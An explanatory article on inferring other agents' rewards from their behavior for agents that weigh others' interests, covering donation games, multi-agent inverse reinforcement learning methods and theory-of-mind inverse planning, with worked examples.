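# Inferring what other agents want from their behavior, for agents that weigh others' interests

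## Why must an agent that cares about others infer what they want?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called its reward. Usually a designer specifies the reward, and the agent's behavior follows from it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with the behavior of an agent, such as a person, an animal, or a program, and infers a reward that could have produced it.

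An *other-regarding agent* has an objective that includes how well other agents do. It can rarely see their rewards, so it usually has to solve the inverse problem of inferring those rewards from what the agents do. The *Observer* is the agent that draws the inference, and the *observed agent* is the one it watches, called the *co-player* when both take part in the same game.

### A game with a cost and a benefit

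Most of the difficulty appears even in a very small game. Two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to give or keep. Giving lowers the giver's payoff by c = 1 and raises the other player's by b = 3. Keeping changes neither payoff. Each cell below lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 gives | Player 2 keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 gives** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 keeps** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

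Game theorists call this the donation game, a form of the prisoner's dilemma. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* presents it as the basic model of altruism and illustrates it with two people, each with a factor in their blood that the other lacks.

A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state. In this table, player 2's reward function assigns 3 to keeping while player 1 gives. The *return* is the sum of an agent's rewards over time, with each reward usually multiplied by a discount factor γ for every round of delay. If both players give for three rounds and γ is 0.9, each has a return of 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42. A *policy* sets the probability of each action in each state. One example is "give if the other player gave last time, otherwise keep".

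That policy only makes sense if there is a previous round, and a *Markov game* can have one. A Markov game consists of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule by which the agents' joint actions determine the next state (possibly with some randomness), and a separate reward function for each agent. The repeated donation game is a Markov game whose state is the previous round's choices. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses another Markov game for its experiments, a video-game-like world called Cleanup. In Cleanup, five agents collect apples worth 1 each while waste builds up in the water supply on which the apples depend. Cleaning the water brings back the apples for everybody but earns the cleaner nothing, so it is a form of giving, spread out over space and time.

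A *best response* is a policy that maximizes an agent's expected return given what the others are doing. For a player 2 that considers only its own payoff, keeping is always the best response, since it saves 1 whether or not player 1 gives. In most games, the best response depends on what the others do. In the Stag Hunt described in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017), two players get 2 each if they hunt together, a player who forages gets 1, and a player who hunts alone gets less than 1. Each player's best response is therefore to do whatever the other does. An Observer who saw two players foraging and concluded that neither wanted a stag would be wrong, because both would prefer to hunt if the other did.

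Agents' policies form a *Nash equilibrium* when each policy is a best response to the others, so that no agent gains by changing its policy alone. Leaving aside randomized equilibria, the Stag Hunt has two, one in which both players hunt and one in which both forage. The donation game has one, in which both players keep and get 0, although each would get 2 if both gave.

Nash equilibrium is an awkward assumption when learning from behavior, because real agents make mistakes. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that it leaves no room for suboptimal actions. Under that assumption, a single gift from a self-interested player 2 would be impossible rather than just unlikely. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) instead uses the *quantal response equilibrium*, from McKelvey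 and Palfrey's 1995 work, which allows for mistakes. Each agent takes every action with some probability, favoring those with higher expected returns given the other agents' similarly noisy policies. In the usual version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its expected return), where β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows its behavior approaches a Nash equilibrium. In the donation game, giving is always worth 1 less than keeping, so a self-interested player gives with probability 1/(1 + e^β). This is 50% at β = 0, 27% at β = 1, and just under 5% at β = 3.

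### An objective with an unobserved term

The simplest way to make player 1 other-regarding is to add a share of player 2's reward to its own:

R₁ = r₁ + λ r₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are *intrinsic rewards*, what each player wants for itself before any concern for others, and λ is the *altruism weight*. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) use this form in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, and in larger groups they average over the other agents. With λ = 0, player 1 ignores player 2. With λ = 1, it counts player 2's reward as much as its own, and with λ = −1, it benefits as much from player 2's losses as from its own gains. Peysakhovich and Lerer instead put weights 1 − α and α on the two rewards, so their "fully prosocial" agent, at α = 0.5, makes the same choices as an agent with λ = 1.

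In the donation game, giving changes R₁ by −1 + 3λ, so player 1 should give whenever λ exceeds 1/3. This is easy to calculate because the table supplies the benefit to player 2, b = 3, but the true value of b depends on player 2's condition. If player 2's blood already contains the factor, b is 0 and the gift is wasted at any positive λ. If the transfusion would make player 2 ill, b is negative and a kind player 1 does harm by giving. No value of λ makes up for a wrong r₂. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) describes a similar distinction that psychologists draw within empathy. Cognitive empathy is the estimate of how another is doing, and motivational empathy, the only part that the altruism weight represents, is the drive to do something about it.

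Many prosocial learning agents never have to infer what others want, because their designers give them the other agents' rewards directly. Peysakhovich and Lerer put the partner's actual reward into the agent's objective. Hughes and colleagues, whose agents dislike unequal outcomes, let every agent observe a running total of every player's reward at each step.

This is legitimate for studying what concern for others does to a group of learners, but we learn much less from it about agents outside a simulator. Mohamed and colleagues observe that autonomous vehicles from different manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to one another, and that success with such a signal does not show whether agents could learn to cooperate without it. Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that the agents in their model know one another's intrinsic rewards. They defend this as reasonable among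 individuals who are familiar with each other, but that defense does not extend to strangers.

Player 1 can sometimes just ask what player 2 wants, but player 2 may gain by exaggerating. Suppose λ is 0.2, so that player 1 gives only if b is above 5. Player 2, whose true benefit is 3, then gets nothing by telling the truth and gets 3 by claiming that its benefit is 6. The more an agent's generosity depends on what others report, the more those others gain by exaggerating. Behavior is attractive as evidence because misleading someone through behavior normally means giving up something one wants, whereas a false report may require no sacrifice.

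### Running a model of choice backwards

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the basic problem of how to use an agent's observed, optimal behavior to find the reward function it is optimizing. They had in mind teaching a machine a skill by having it watch someone skilled, and finding out what a natural system, such as a foraging animal, is optimizing.

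In every solution, the Observer first assumes some link from rewards to behavior, then uses it to work backwards from behavior to rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call this link a behavioral model, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. In the simplest model, the agent acts optimally. In another, Boltzmann rationality, the agent prefers better actions in the noisy way described above. In a third, the agent balances getting reward against keeping its choices random.

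The donation game shows how the inversion goes. Suppose player 1 watches player 2 in 100 separate one-shot games, each against a new partner, and sees it give 27 times and keep 73 times. Under the noisy model, the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities equals β times the difference in their value. So

value of keeping − value of giving = (1/β) × ln(73/27) ≈ 0.99/β.

If player 1 assumes β = 1, it correctly concludes that giving lowers player 2's reward by about 1. If it assumes β = 2, it infers half that from the same data. These choices determine only the product of the rationality parameter β and the difference in value, so player 1 needs something other than these choices to separate the two. An error in the assumed model therefore causes an error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate studied this kind of error in general and found that a very mild mistake in the behavioral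 model can produce a very large one in the reward.

Even with the correct β, player 1 learns only what player 2 gives up by making a gift. Player 1 needs to know b, how much receiving a gift is worth to player 2. It learns nothing about b from player 2's choices, because whether player 2 gets the 3 depends only on player 1's choice.

### Imitating an agent and serving its interests

Whether such a gap matters depends on what the Observer wants the reward for. Much of the early success of IRL was in imitation, where the gap hardly matters. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) considered a learner that watches an expert, with driving as one application, and assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation. Suppose two of the features are speed and distance from other cars. If the learner drives so that its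 expected totals of speed and distance match the expert's, it earns the same return as the expert whatever the weights are, because equal totals give equal weighted sums. The learner can therefore perform about as well as the expert without finding out how the expert trades speed against distance. But an agent that wants to help the driver, say by choosing between a faster road and an emptier one for them, needs to know the weights.

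According to Skalse and Abate, inferred preferences must be the agent's real ones when the aim is to understand what the agent wants, which they call preference elicitation. When the aim is imitation, the inferred preferences only need to help reproduce the agent's behavior.

An intermediate use is predicting how an agent will respond to something new. This is a common reason to infer an agent's reward even when copying its policy would be easier. Yu and colleagues note that many researchers regard the reward as the most succinct and transferable description of a task, because an agent can use it to work out new behavior when the environment changes. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, consider a ranger who commits to a patrol and a poacher who responds to it. A reward that perfectly explains the poacher's response to the current patrol may lead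 to a wrong prediction about the response to another. For some games, they prove that observing responses to a single fixed policy is not enough, however long the observation continues. They therefore judge an inferred reward by whether a ranger who plans with it does nearly as well as one who knows the poacher's true reward.

That standard suits a ranger who has no wish to benefit poachers, but it is too weak for an agent that cares about others. Under one hypothesis about player 2, receiving a gift raises player 2's payoff by 3, and under another it lowers that payoff by 3. Under both, giving a gift lowers player 2's payoff by 1. A self-interested player 2 behaves identically under the two hypotheses, whatever policy player 1 adopts. An imitator can therefore pick either hypothesis, and so can a player 1 that cares only about its own payoff, because both predict player 2's choices correctly.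 A player 1 with λ = 1 cannot, because giving adds 2 to its objective if the first hypothesis is true and subtracts 4 if the second is. To serve another agent's interests, the Observer has to be right about how that agent values outcomes that the agent's own choices do not affect, as well as those they do.

The first obstacle is that many rewards fit the same behavior. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and treated it as the key issue for a single agent acting alone. The donation game suggests that the presence of other agents adds to the problem.

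Inference is also harder when the observed agent may itself care about others. Suppose player 2 now gives 73 times in 100. With β = 1, the inversion implies that giving is worth about 1 more to player 2 than keeping. Player 2 may have an altruism weight of 2/3, since 3 × 2/3 − 1 = 1, or it may care nothing for its partners and enjoy giving blood. An Observer that takes everything player 2 does as a sign of what player 2 wants for itself will conclude that it enjoys giving, and may then try to please it by finding it more occasions to donate.

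Both readings also assume that player 2 considers only the present round. If the players meet repeatedly, a selfish player 2 may give now to receive later, and may withhold a gift it would gladly make until player 1 gives first. Villin and Dimitrakakis warn that the same behavior can come from a desire to help, to harm or to manipulate. If player 2 knows that player 1 decides what to give by watching player 2's behavior, player 2 has a reason to act as though it needs the gifts more than it does.

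## How are rewards recovered when every agent is reacting to the others?

Suppose player 2 repeatedly plays the donation game with a partner that copies player 2's previous choice. By giving, player 2 loses one point now and gains three in the next round, which are worth 2.7 now if the discount factor is 0.9. Giving is therefore worth 1.7 points more than keeping, and a self-interested player 2 with β = 1 gives about 85% of the time.

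Single-agent IRL allows for only one decision-maker and treats everything else, including the partner, as part of the environment. An Observer who uses it can explain player 2's behavior with a reward of −1 for giving and 3 for having given in the previous round. This fits all the data, because with this partner player 2 receives a gift exactly when it gave one the round before. But the recovered reward now includes the effect of the partner's habit of returning gifts. If player 2 is paired with a partner that never gives, the reward for having given is still 3, so the Observer predicts that player 2 will go on giving 85% of the time. The real player 2 gives 27% of the time.

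*Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) describes single-agent IRL as ignoring the difference between decision-making agents and a passive environment. This can be harmless, as in a stock market with many traders, where individual actions largely cancel out and each trader can reasonably treat the rest as a random process. But if a few large traders dominate, each must consider what the others might do, and so must anyone trying to infer their rewards.

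In *Soft-Bellman Equilibrium in Affine Markov Games*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the Observer ignores the interaction. Two predators chased a randomly moving prey on a 5 × 5 grid, and an episode ended when both had it within reach. The researchers recorded 100 six-step trajectories from trained predators and fitted rewards to them twice, once with terms that let each player's reward depend on what the others do and once without. They scored each fit by the squared distance between the predicted and observed frequencies of each position and action. The error fell below 1 with the interaction terms and averaged more than 590 without them.

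The interaction terms probably don't explain all of that gap. A single-agent reward can reproduce any policy that gives every action some chance. If the reward of each action is the logarithm of its observed probability, the model at β = 1 behaves exactly as observed. So unless the experiment restricted the rewards, the simpler model could have fit the behavior well, and the gap must come from the search for a good fit. A good fit also proves little about what an agent wants, since a reward built this way fits exactly but is only a record of the behavior.

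### One inversion by hand

Take two players who choose at the same time between L and R, and an Observer who sees one of them pick L 73% of the time and R 27%. As with the 100 donation games, the log-odds give

β × (expected reward of L − expected reward of R) = ln(73/27) ≈ 1.

This time the expected rewards depend on the partner. Let d_L be how much better L is than R when the partner picks L, let d_R be the same difference when the partner picks R, and let q be how often the partner picks L. Then

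β × [q d_L + (1 − q) d_R] = 1.

With β = 1 and q = 1/2, the two differences must add up to 2. Both could be 1, in which case the player simply likes L, or d_L could be 3 and d_R could be −1, in which case the player wants to match its partner. Both possibilities fit the data equally well. If the partner starts picking R every time, a player who likes L still picks L 73% of the time, while a player who wants to match picks L 27% of the time.

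The Observer learns one weighted average of reward differences. An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, prove for a related model of noisy choice that behavior can identify differences in payoff between an agent's own actions. Anything that adds the same amount to the payoff of each of those actions cancels out.

For the rest of the calculation, the Observer has assumed β and the form of the noise, and also that the player considers only the present round and correctly predicts what its partner will do. If the player instead expected its partner to choose L three times in four, the same 73% would mean 0.75 d_L + 0.25 d_R = 1. With d_R at −1, d_L would then be 5/3 instead of 3.

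### The equilibrium as an assumption

Multi-agent IRL usually assumes that the players are in some kind of equilibrium, which determines what they expect of one another. Game theorists call any rule for how players' choices fit together, such as a kind of equilibrium, a *solution concept*. Lin and colleagues point out that the Observer must know the solution concept beforehand, because the players' actions do not reveal it.

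The Observer's assumption about how the players choose can reverse the conclusion. Suppose both players of the donation game always give. An Observer who assumes that they maximize their total payoff can explain this with the original table, since mutual giving yields a total of 4 and no other outcome yields more than 2. An Observer who assumes a Nash equilibrium must conclude that giving does not lower a player's own payoff, because otherwise each player would do better by keeping. The total-payoff assumption also builds in concern for others, since it treats both players as though they had an altruism weight of 1 and coordinated successfully.

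The early methods avoided much of this difficulty by restricting the games. Natarajan and colleagues' *Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning* (2010) covered several agents but, according to Lin and colleagues, not their interactions. Reddy and colleagues (2012) assumed an equilibrium and inferred the agents' rewards one at a time, but only for games in which no player's reward depends on the others' actions. That excludes the donation game, where everything a player gains comes from its partner's action.

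In *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-person Zero-sum Games* (2014), Lin, Beling and Cogill studied games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Their Bayesian method multiplies the prior probability of each possible reward by the probability that the reward would produce the observed behavior, then returns the most probable reward. This works only if each reward yields a definite prediction of behavior. Zero-sum games have a solution that is unique enough for this, but in the Stag Hunt the same rewards support both hunting and foraging, so they do not determine how probable either one is. Zero-sum games are also of little use for studying concern for others, because the two players' rewards always cancel and an agent with λ = 1 therefore has nothing to gain or lose.

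Lin and colleagues considered five solution concepts for two-player games in general. The players may maximize their total payoff, play an adversarial equilibrium, play a coordination equilibrium such as both hunting stag in a stag hunt, or play whichever Nash or correlated equilibrium has the highest total payoff. In a correlated equilibrium, the players' actions may depend on a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and no player gains by departing from the action the signal indicates.

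For total-payoff maximization and the adversarial and coordination equilibria, Lin and colleagues derived linear conditions that a reward meets exactly when the observed policies are the unique solution. These conditions turn the Bayesian search into a convex optimization problem, in which any local optimum is also a global one. They knew of no such conditions for the best Nash and correlated equilibria. For those equilibria, they considered all the rewards that make the observed behavior an equilibrium and favored those that bring the total payoff close to the best available. They also favored rewards on a large scale, since a reward of zero everywhere would otherwise qualify. They validated the methods on grid-world games, assuming that the Observer knows both players' policies or can estimate them accurately.

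### Looking for profitable deviations

Another approach measures how far behavior is from equilibrium. A player's *regret* is what it could have gained by acting differently. A self-interested player who gives in 27% of one-shot donation games has an average regret of 0.27.

*Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) combines regret with the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most random prediction consistent with the evidence. The method covers single-round games in which, as Yu and colleagues describe it, rewards are weighted sums of features chosen in advance. It finds the weights by gradient steps. Waugh and colleagues think its most appealing quality is perhaps that it needs little data.

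*Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) treats the search as a min-max contest between two imaginary opponents. A "stabilizer" proposes payoffs, and a "destabilizer" finds the deviations that would gain the players the most under those payoffs. The stabilizer then adjusts the payoffs to minimize that gain, called the *exploitability*. If both players of the donation game give, the destabilizer has each of them keep instead and gain c. The stabilizer responds by lowering c until they gain nothing by keeping.

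If every payoff in a game is zero, no agent can gain by deviating, so any behavior is an equilibrium. Goktas and colleagues therefore assume that the Observer knows the form of the payoffs and lacks only certain parameters. Even so, they look for parameters that explain the behavior, without guaranteeing that these are the true ones.

They tested the method on 500 artificial markets of each type, measuring exploitability and how often the method found the true parameters. In markets where a buyer's satisfaction is a weighted sum of the quantities it buys, the method always recovered the buyers' budgets when only the budgets were unknown. When the buyers' valuations of the goods were also unknown, it recovered the true parameters in only 12% of markets, although the average exploitability was just 0.0119. An Observer who checked only whether the payoffs explained the buyers' behavior would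 have noticed little wrong. In markets with Cobb-Douglas preferences, another common form, the equilibrium is unique, and the method recovered both budgets and valuations in 99.6% of markets.

Goktas and colleagues also fitted a market model to Spanish electricity data. Its price forecasts had half the mean squared error of those from ARIMA, a standard statistical method. This is evidence that the model predicts well, but the payoffs it inferred for Spanish electricity consumers can't be checked because nobody has the true ones.

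### Extracting a reward from a classifier

Yu and colleagues designed their method, MA-AIRL, for larger games whose rules the Observer does not know. It uses its own noisy equilibrium, defined by a hypothetical process in which the agents take turns revising their actions, each responding noisily to what the others are currently doing. After many revisions, each combination of actions occurs with a stable frequency, and those frequencies are the equilibrium.

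Calculating the probability of all the agents' actions together is intractable. Yu and colleagues replace it with a *pseudolikelihood*, the product of each agent's probability of acting as it did given what the others did. They prove that with enough data this leads to the same rewards as the exact probability would.

In the L and R game, the Observer would now look separately at the rounds in which the partner picked L. A player who wants to match, with differences of 3 and −1, picks L in 95% of those rounds and in 27% of the others. A player who simply likes L picks it 73% of the time in both. The Observer can now distinguish these two hypotheses, which it could not do before, but only because the model lets a player's choice depend on the choice its partner is making at the same moment.

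To find the rewards, the method trains an imitator and a classifier for each agent. The classifier estimates the probability that an action came from the demonstrator and not from the imitator:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + q)

Here q is the imitator's probability of taking the action, and f is a score that the classifier learns. The classifier learns to distinguish the imitator's actions from the real player's, while the imitator learns to make that harder. If the imitator matches the player exactly, D is 1/2 for every action, which requires f = ln q. For a player who picks L 73% of the time, f is −0.31 for L and −1.31 for R. The difference is 1, as in the inversion by hand. In games with several states, f also reflects an action's later consequences, so the method splits f into an estimated reward and a change in the value of the state.

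An earlier imitation method, MA-GAIL, also trains a classifier, but without this built-in formula. When its imitator succeeds, the classifier outputs 1/2 for every input, so its output contains no information about rewards.

Yu and colleagues compared the methods in simulated worlds of moving particles, using 200 demonstration episodes of 50 steps each. When three agents had to cover three landmarks together, the demonstrators averaged a return of −43.2 and random agents averaged −391.3. MA-AIRL reached −47.5 and MA-GAIL reached −52.8. In a task where a speaker guides a listener to a landmark, both methods came within 0.1 of the demonstrators' return of −12.7.

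In the third task, an adversary tried to stop an agent from reaching a target. The agent's return was −6.8 against the original adversary, −7.4 against the one trained with MA-AIRL, and −6.9 against the one trained with MA-GAIL. Yu and colleagues count the MA-AIRL result as a success because the learned adversary was more effective. It is less convincing as imitation, since the MA-GAIL adversary came closer to the original's effect.

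Those figures measure behavior. To test the recovered rewards, Yu and colleagues correlated them with the true rewards, which the algorithm was not given. In the adversarial task, the average Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rise together along a straight line, was 0.69 for MA-AIRL and 0.45 for MA-GAIL. They report that MA-AIRL's correlations were also much higher in the cooperative tasks, where MA-GAIL's were 0.56 and 0.61.

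Correlation between recovered and true rewards does not detect errors of scale, which matter to an agent that means to help. Multiplying every recovered reward by ten leaves the correlation unchanged, but in the donation game it would turn a benefit of 3 into one of 30. Player 1 would then give at any altruism weight above 1/30, when the true threshold is 1/3.

### Separating preferences from expectations

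An agent that moves at the same time as its partner cannot see the partner's action, so it has to act on a belief about it. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds its method around this belief. Choosing a solution concept then means choosing what each agent believes about the others. If each agent's belief matches the others' actual policies, and everyone chooses noisily, the result is a quantal response equilibrium. If agents reason only a fixed number of steps ahead about one another, each believes that the others reason one step less than it does.

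The method represents each action by the features of the situations it leads to, summed over time with the usual discounting and averaged over what the agent expects others to do. Suppose the features in the repeated donation game are "player 2 gave" and "player 2 received", and player 2 attaches weights w_g and w_r to them. With a partner that copies, giving once adds 1 to the "gave" total and 0.9 to the "received" total, so player 2's 85% rate of giving implies that w_g + 0.9 w_r = 1.7. With a partner that never gives, its 27% rate implies that w_g = −1, so w_r = 3, the true benefit. Unlike the single-agent reward, this one attaches the 3 to the partner's gift, so the prediction changes when player 2 expects the partner to behave differently.

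MA-UITD learns the features as well as the weights. One part of the training adjusts them so that the agent's recorded actions score higher than the alternatives. Another part enforces consistency over time by requiring the feature total expected after an action to equal the features of the next situation plus the discounted total from there on. The method needs only a fixed set of recordings and assumes that each agent's beliefs about the others match how they actually behaved in those recordings. Zhang and colleagues claim to find rewards compatible with the behavior, but leave open whether these are the true ones.

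They compared it with MA-AIRL and with MAMQL, a 2025 method by Haynam and colleagues that also averages over other agents' behavior. In Simple Spread, two agents cover two landmarks. In Simple Push, an adversary tries to keep another agent from a target. In Gems, each agent can collect its own gem for 1 point or join the other in collecting a purple gem for 6. The demonstrators do these equally often. The table gives the average true return and the Pearson correlation between inferred and true rewards.

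| Task | Measure | Demonstrators | MA-AIRL | MAMQL | MA-UITD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | Return | −21.6 | −22.1 | −28.1 | −21.8 |
| | Correlation | | 0.64 | −0.14 | 0.94 |
| Simple Push, agent seeking the target | Return | −7.2 | −7.9 | −7.4 | −7.3 |
| | Correlation | | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Simple Push, adversary | Return | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| | Correlation | | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
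| Gems | Return | 3.6 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| | Correlation | | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

MAMQL shows most clearly that a method can reproduce behavior without recovering the rewards accurately. In Gems, 51% of the gems its agents collected were purple, close to the demonstrators' 50%, but its rewards had a correlation of only 0.14 with the true ones. MA-AIRL's agents never collected a purple gem, so an Observer who relied on them would have missed the cooperation. MA-UITD recovered rewards best throughout. In versions of the tasks with continuous movement, its correlations ranged from 0.34 for the adversary to 0.83 in Simple Spread.

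Zhang and colleagues calculated these correlations on new episodes by the same demonstrators. They caution that recordings contain little evidence about rewards in states that the demonstrators rarely reach, and a new partner may lead an agent into those states. An and Du test separately for imitating behavior, recovering payoffs and predicting behavior under changed conditions. They report that their method, designed for agents that are still learning, recovers payoff differences and predicts behavior under changed conditions about as well as exhaustive enumeration in small games.

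Zhang and colleagues also applied MA-UITD to pairs of mice that had to go to the same reward zone to get a reward. One mouse in each pair tended to lead and the other to follow. The inferred reward depended mostly on location for leaders, while for followers it rose steeply as they got close to their partner. This difference was statistically significant across five pairs (p = 0.026). Followers may value closeness only because it helps them get the reward, not because they like company. The model can't rule this out, because it added up separate terms for each mouse's position and the distance between them, with no term for both being in a reward zone together.

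### The cost of more agents

If each of n agents has M actions, there are Mⁿ combinations of actions, and the reward may differ for each one in every state. Twenty players of the donation game, with two actions each, have about a million combinations per round. There is also no known efficient algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium for games in general.

Chen and colleagues solve for an equilibrium every time they adjust the rewards, and their three-player game took about 31 rounds of adjustment. Goktas and colleagues avoid this if the Observer knows the players' complete policies, because they then only need to look for deviations from those policies. In one-round games, the number of steps grows as 1/ε² for a tolerance of ε. For Markov games, their bound on the number of steps grows as 1/ε¹⁰, so halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by about a thousand. If the Observer has only records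 of play, the method must find equilibrium policies along with the payoffs, and it guarantees only a solution that small changes would not improve.

MA-AIRL does not solve for an equilibrium, but it has to train a policy for every agent in a simulator. MA-UITD needs neither a simulator nor repeated policy training. An and Du keep the other agents' actions as recorded and try each agent's alternatives in turn. With n agents and M actions each, this takes n × M evaluations per step, which for the twenty donors is 40 instead of about a million. An and Du ran games with a hundred participants. The particle, gem and grid experiments of Yu, Zhang, Chen and their colleagues had only two or three agents, so they provide little evidence about larger groups.

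In all these methods the Observer is outside the game, whereas player 1 is usually in it. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, study a learner that knows its own reward and infers the other agent's while playing. It computes a joint policy from its current estimates, plays its own part, and re-estimates the other agent's reward from the response. Then it adjusts its own part to increase its return. Each adjustment changes the behavior it learns from next. Calculating this effect exactly takes time proportional to the square of the episode's length, but an approximation takes time proportional to the length. In four experiments the learner performed about as well as methods with access to additional information. The learner tries to increase only its own reward, and it uses the other agent's reward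 only to anticipate what that agent will do.

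## How do theory-of-mind models work out what a co-player wants and whom it means to help?

Yu and colleagues' method learned rewards from 200 recorded episodes, but player 1 may have to decide whether to give after seeing player 2 act only two or three times. People often judge one another on about that little evidence. Ullman, Baker and colleagues note in *Help or Hinder* that adults who watch a short video of moving geometric shapes spontaneously see some of them as helping, hindering or protecting others.

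Psychologists use *theory of mind* to mean the ability to explain and predict an agent's behavior from its beliefs, goals and preferences. Computational models of this ability work backward from actions to goals using a model of how agents choose, as IRL does. But they usually compare a short list of possible goals instead of searching all possible rewards, so a few actions can be enough to tell the goals apart.

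### Inferring a goal from two moves

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand actions by inverting a model of how agents plan. The model gives the probability of each action under each goal the agent might have. The observer then applies Bayes' rule, as in the Bayesian method for zero-sum games, multiplying each goal's prior probability by the probability of the observed action under that goal and rescaling the products to add up to 100%.

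Suppose a visitor is walking through a park laid out as a grid. A flower is two squares up and two to the left, and a tree is two squares up and two to the right. Most visitors go to the tree, so the Observer's prior is 70% for the tree and 30% for the flower. Each step lowers the visitor's reward by 1, and the visitor chooses noisily with β = 1. A step away from the goal makes the whole trip two steps longer, so the visitor takes it e⁻² (about 0.14) times as often as a step toward the goal. For either goal, two directions lead toward it and two lead away, so the visitor takes each direction toward it 44% of the time and each direction away from it 6% of the time.

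The visitor first moves up. This has a probability of 44% under either goal, so the Observer learns nothing and the flower stays at 30%. The visitor then moves left, which has a probability of 44% if the goal is the flower and 6% if it is the tree:

flower: 0.30 × 0.44 = 0.132

tree: 0.70 × 0.06 = 0.042

The flower's probability is now 0.132/(0.132 + 0.042), or 76%. A second step to the left would raise it to 96%.

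How much a step reveals about a visitor's goal depends on the surroundings. If a wall blocked the way to the tree and the only gap was on the left, a visitor heading for either goal would move left, and the Observer would learn nothing from it. In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe used two experiments to test several models of this kind on judgments people made during a sequence of movements and in retrospect.

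### Helping and hindering as goals

An agent's goal can also be that another agent succeeds or fails. Ullman and colleagues give a helper this reward:

helper's reward = ρ × (the other agent's expected reward) − (cost of the helper's own action)

The parameter ρ serves as the altruism weight λ, and is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. However, each agent in the model has either a social goal or an object of its own to reach, never both, so the model can't represent an agent that wants the flower but would also like to help.

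To recognize help, the Observer has to infer both agents' goals together. Suppose the visitor above is a small agent with a 76% chance of wanting the flower, and a large agent pushes it left, toward the flower. Suppose also that a helper is 7.4 times as likely as a hinderer to give this push if the small agent wants the flower, and that the ratio is reversed if it wants the tree. With equal priors for helping and hindering, the probability that the large agent is helping is 70%. Even a much clearer push could not raise this above 76%, the probability that the small agent wants the flower.

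Ullman and colleagues tested the model with 20 adults, who watched a large and a small agent move around a maze containing a flower and a tree. The large agent could push the small one, and in half of the 24 scenarios it could also move a boulder. In one scenario, the large agent walked over the flower and the tree, which suggested it might want one of them, and then moved to block the small agent's path. In another, it moved the boulder aside and pushed the small agent onto the flower. The researchers stopped each video at four points, which gave 96 clips, and asked participants whether the large agent wanted the flower, wanted the tree, was helping or was hindering.

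The rival model used ten visual cues instead of a planner to predict people's answers. The cues included the distance between the agents and whether that distance had just changed. Across all the goals, the inverse-planning model's predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the cue-based model. The inverse-planning model's correlation was 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering, a little higher than for the flower (0.79) and the tree (0.77).

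The overall difference is small, but the comparison gave the cues an advantage. Ullman and colleagues fitted the cues' weights directly to the participants' answers, while for the planning model they only chose ranges of parameter values that suited the data. The planning model also uses a single principle to explain actions that look quite different. It identifies pushing someone forward, clearing the path and stepping aside as help because each brings the other agent closer to its goal.

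These correlations measure agreement with human onlookers, who may be wrong about what an agent wants. The helper in the model also knows the other agent's goal from the start, so only the onlooker has to infer anything, whereas Player 1 isn't told its co-player's goal. In *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition*, Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013) used experiments with 10-month-olds and a Bayesian model to examine whether such judgments depend on inferring mental states at all.

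### Reasoning about another agent's reasoning

If player 2 is also trying to work out player 1's goals, player 1 has to consider what player 2 believes about them. That belief may depend on what player 2 thinks player 1 believes, and so on without end. Ullman and colleagues limit this regress by letting their agents represent another agent's reasoning about them, but nothing deeper.

Limited-depth models generalize this. An agent at depth 0 follows a simple rule without thinking about the others, and an agent at any higher depth believes that the others reason one step less than it does. The Observer then needs to know the agent's depth as well as its reward, because a mistake about one can cause a mistake about the other.

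Suppose a driver wants to pull out in front of an approaching car. For a cautious driver, pulling out is worth 2 if the other car slows down and −10 if it does not, and waiting is worth 0. Drivers of depth 0 keep going. A cautious driver of depth 1 expects the other car to keep going, so waits. A cautious driver of depth 2 expects the other driver to be of depth 1 and therefore to slow down, so pulls out. A reckless driver, who gets 1 even if the other car does not slow down, pulls out at either depth.

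Now the Observer sees a driver pull out. Suppose that drivers are equally likely to be reckless or cautious, and that they do what they intend 90% of the time. An Observer who assumes that all drivers have depth 1 puts the probability that this one is reckless at 90%. If depths 1 and 2 are equally likely, the probability is only 64%, because the driver may be a cautious one who expected the other car to slow down. To separate the two explanations, the Observer needs to see the driver meet a truck that is too heavy to slow down in time, because a cautious driver of either depth will wait for it and a reckless one will not.

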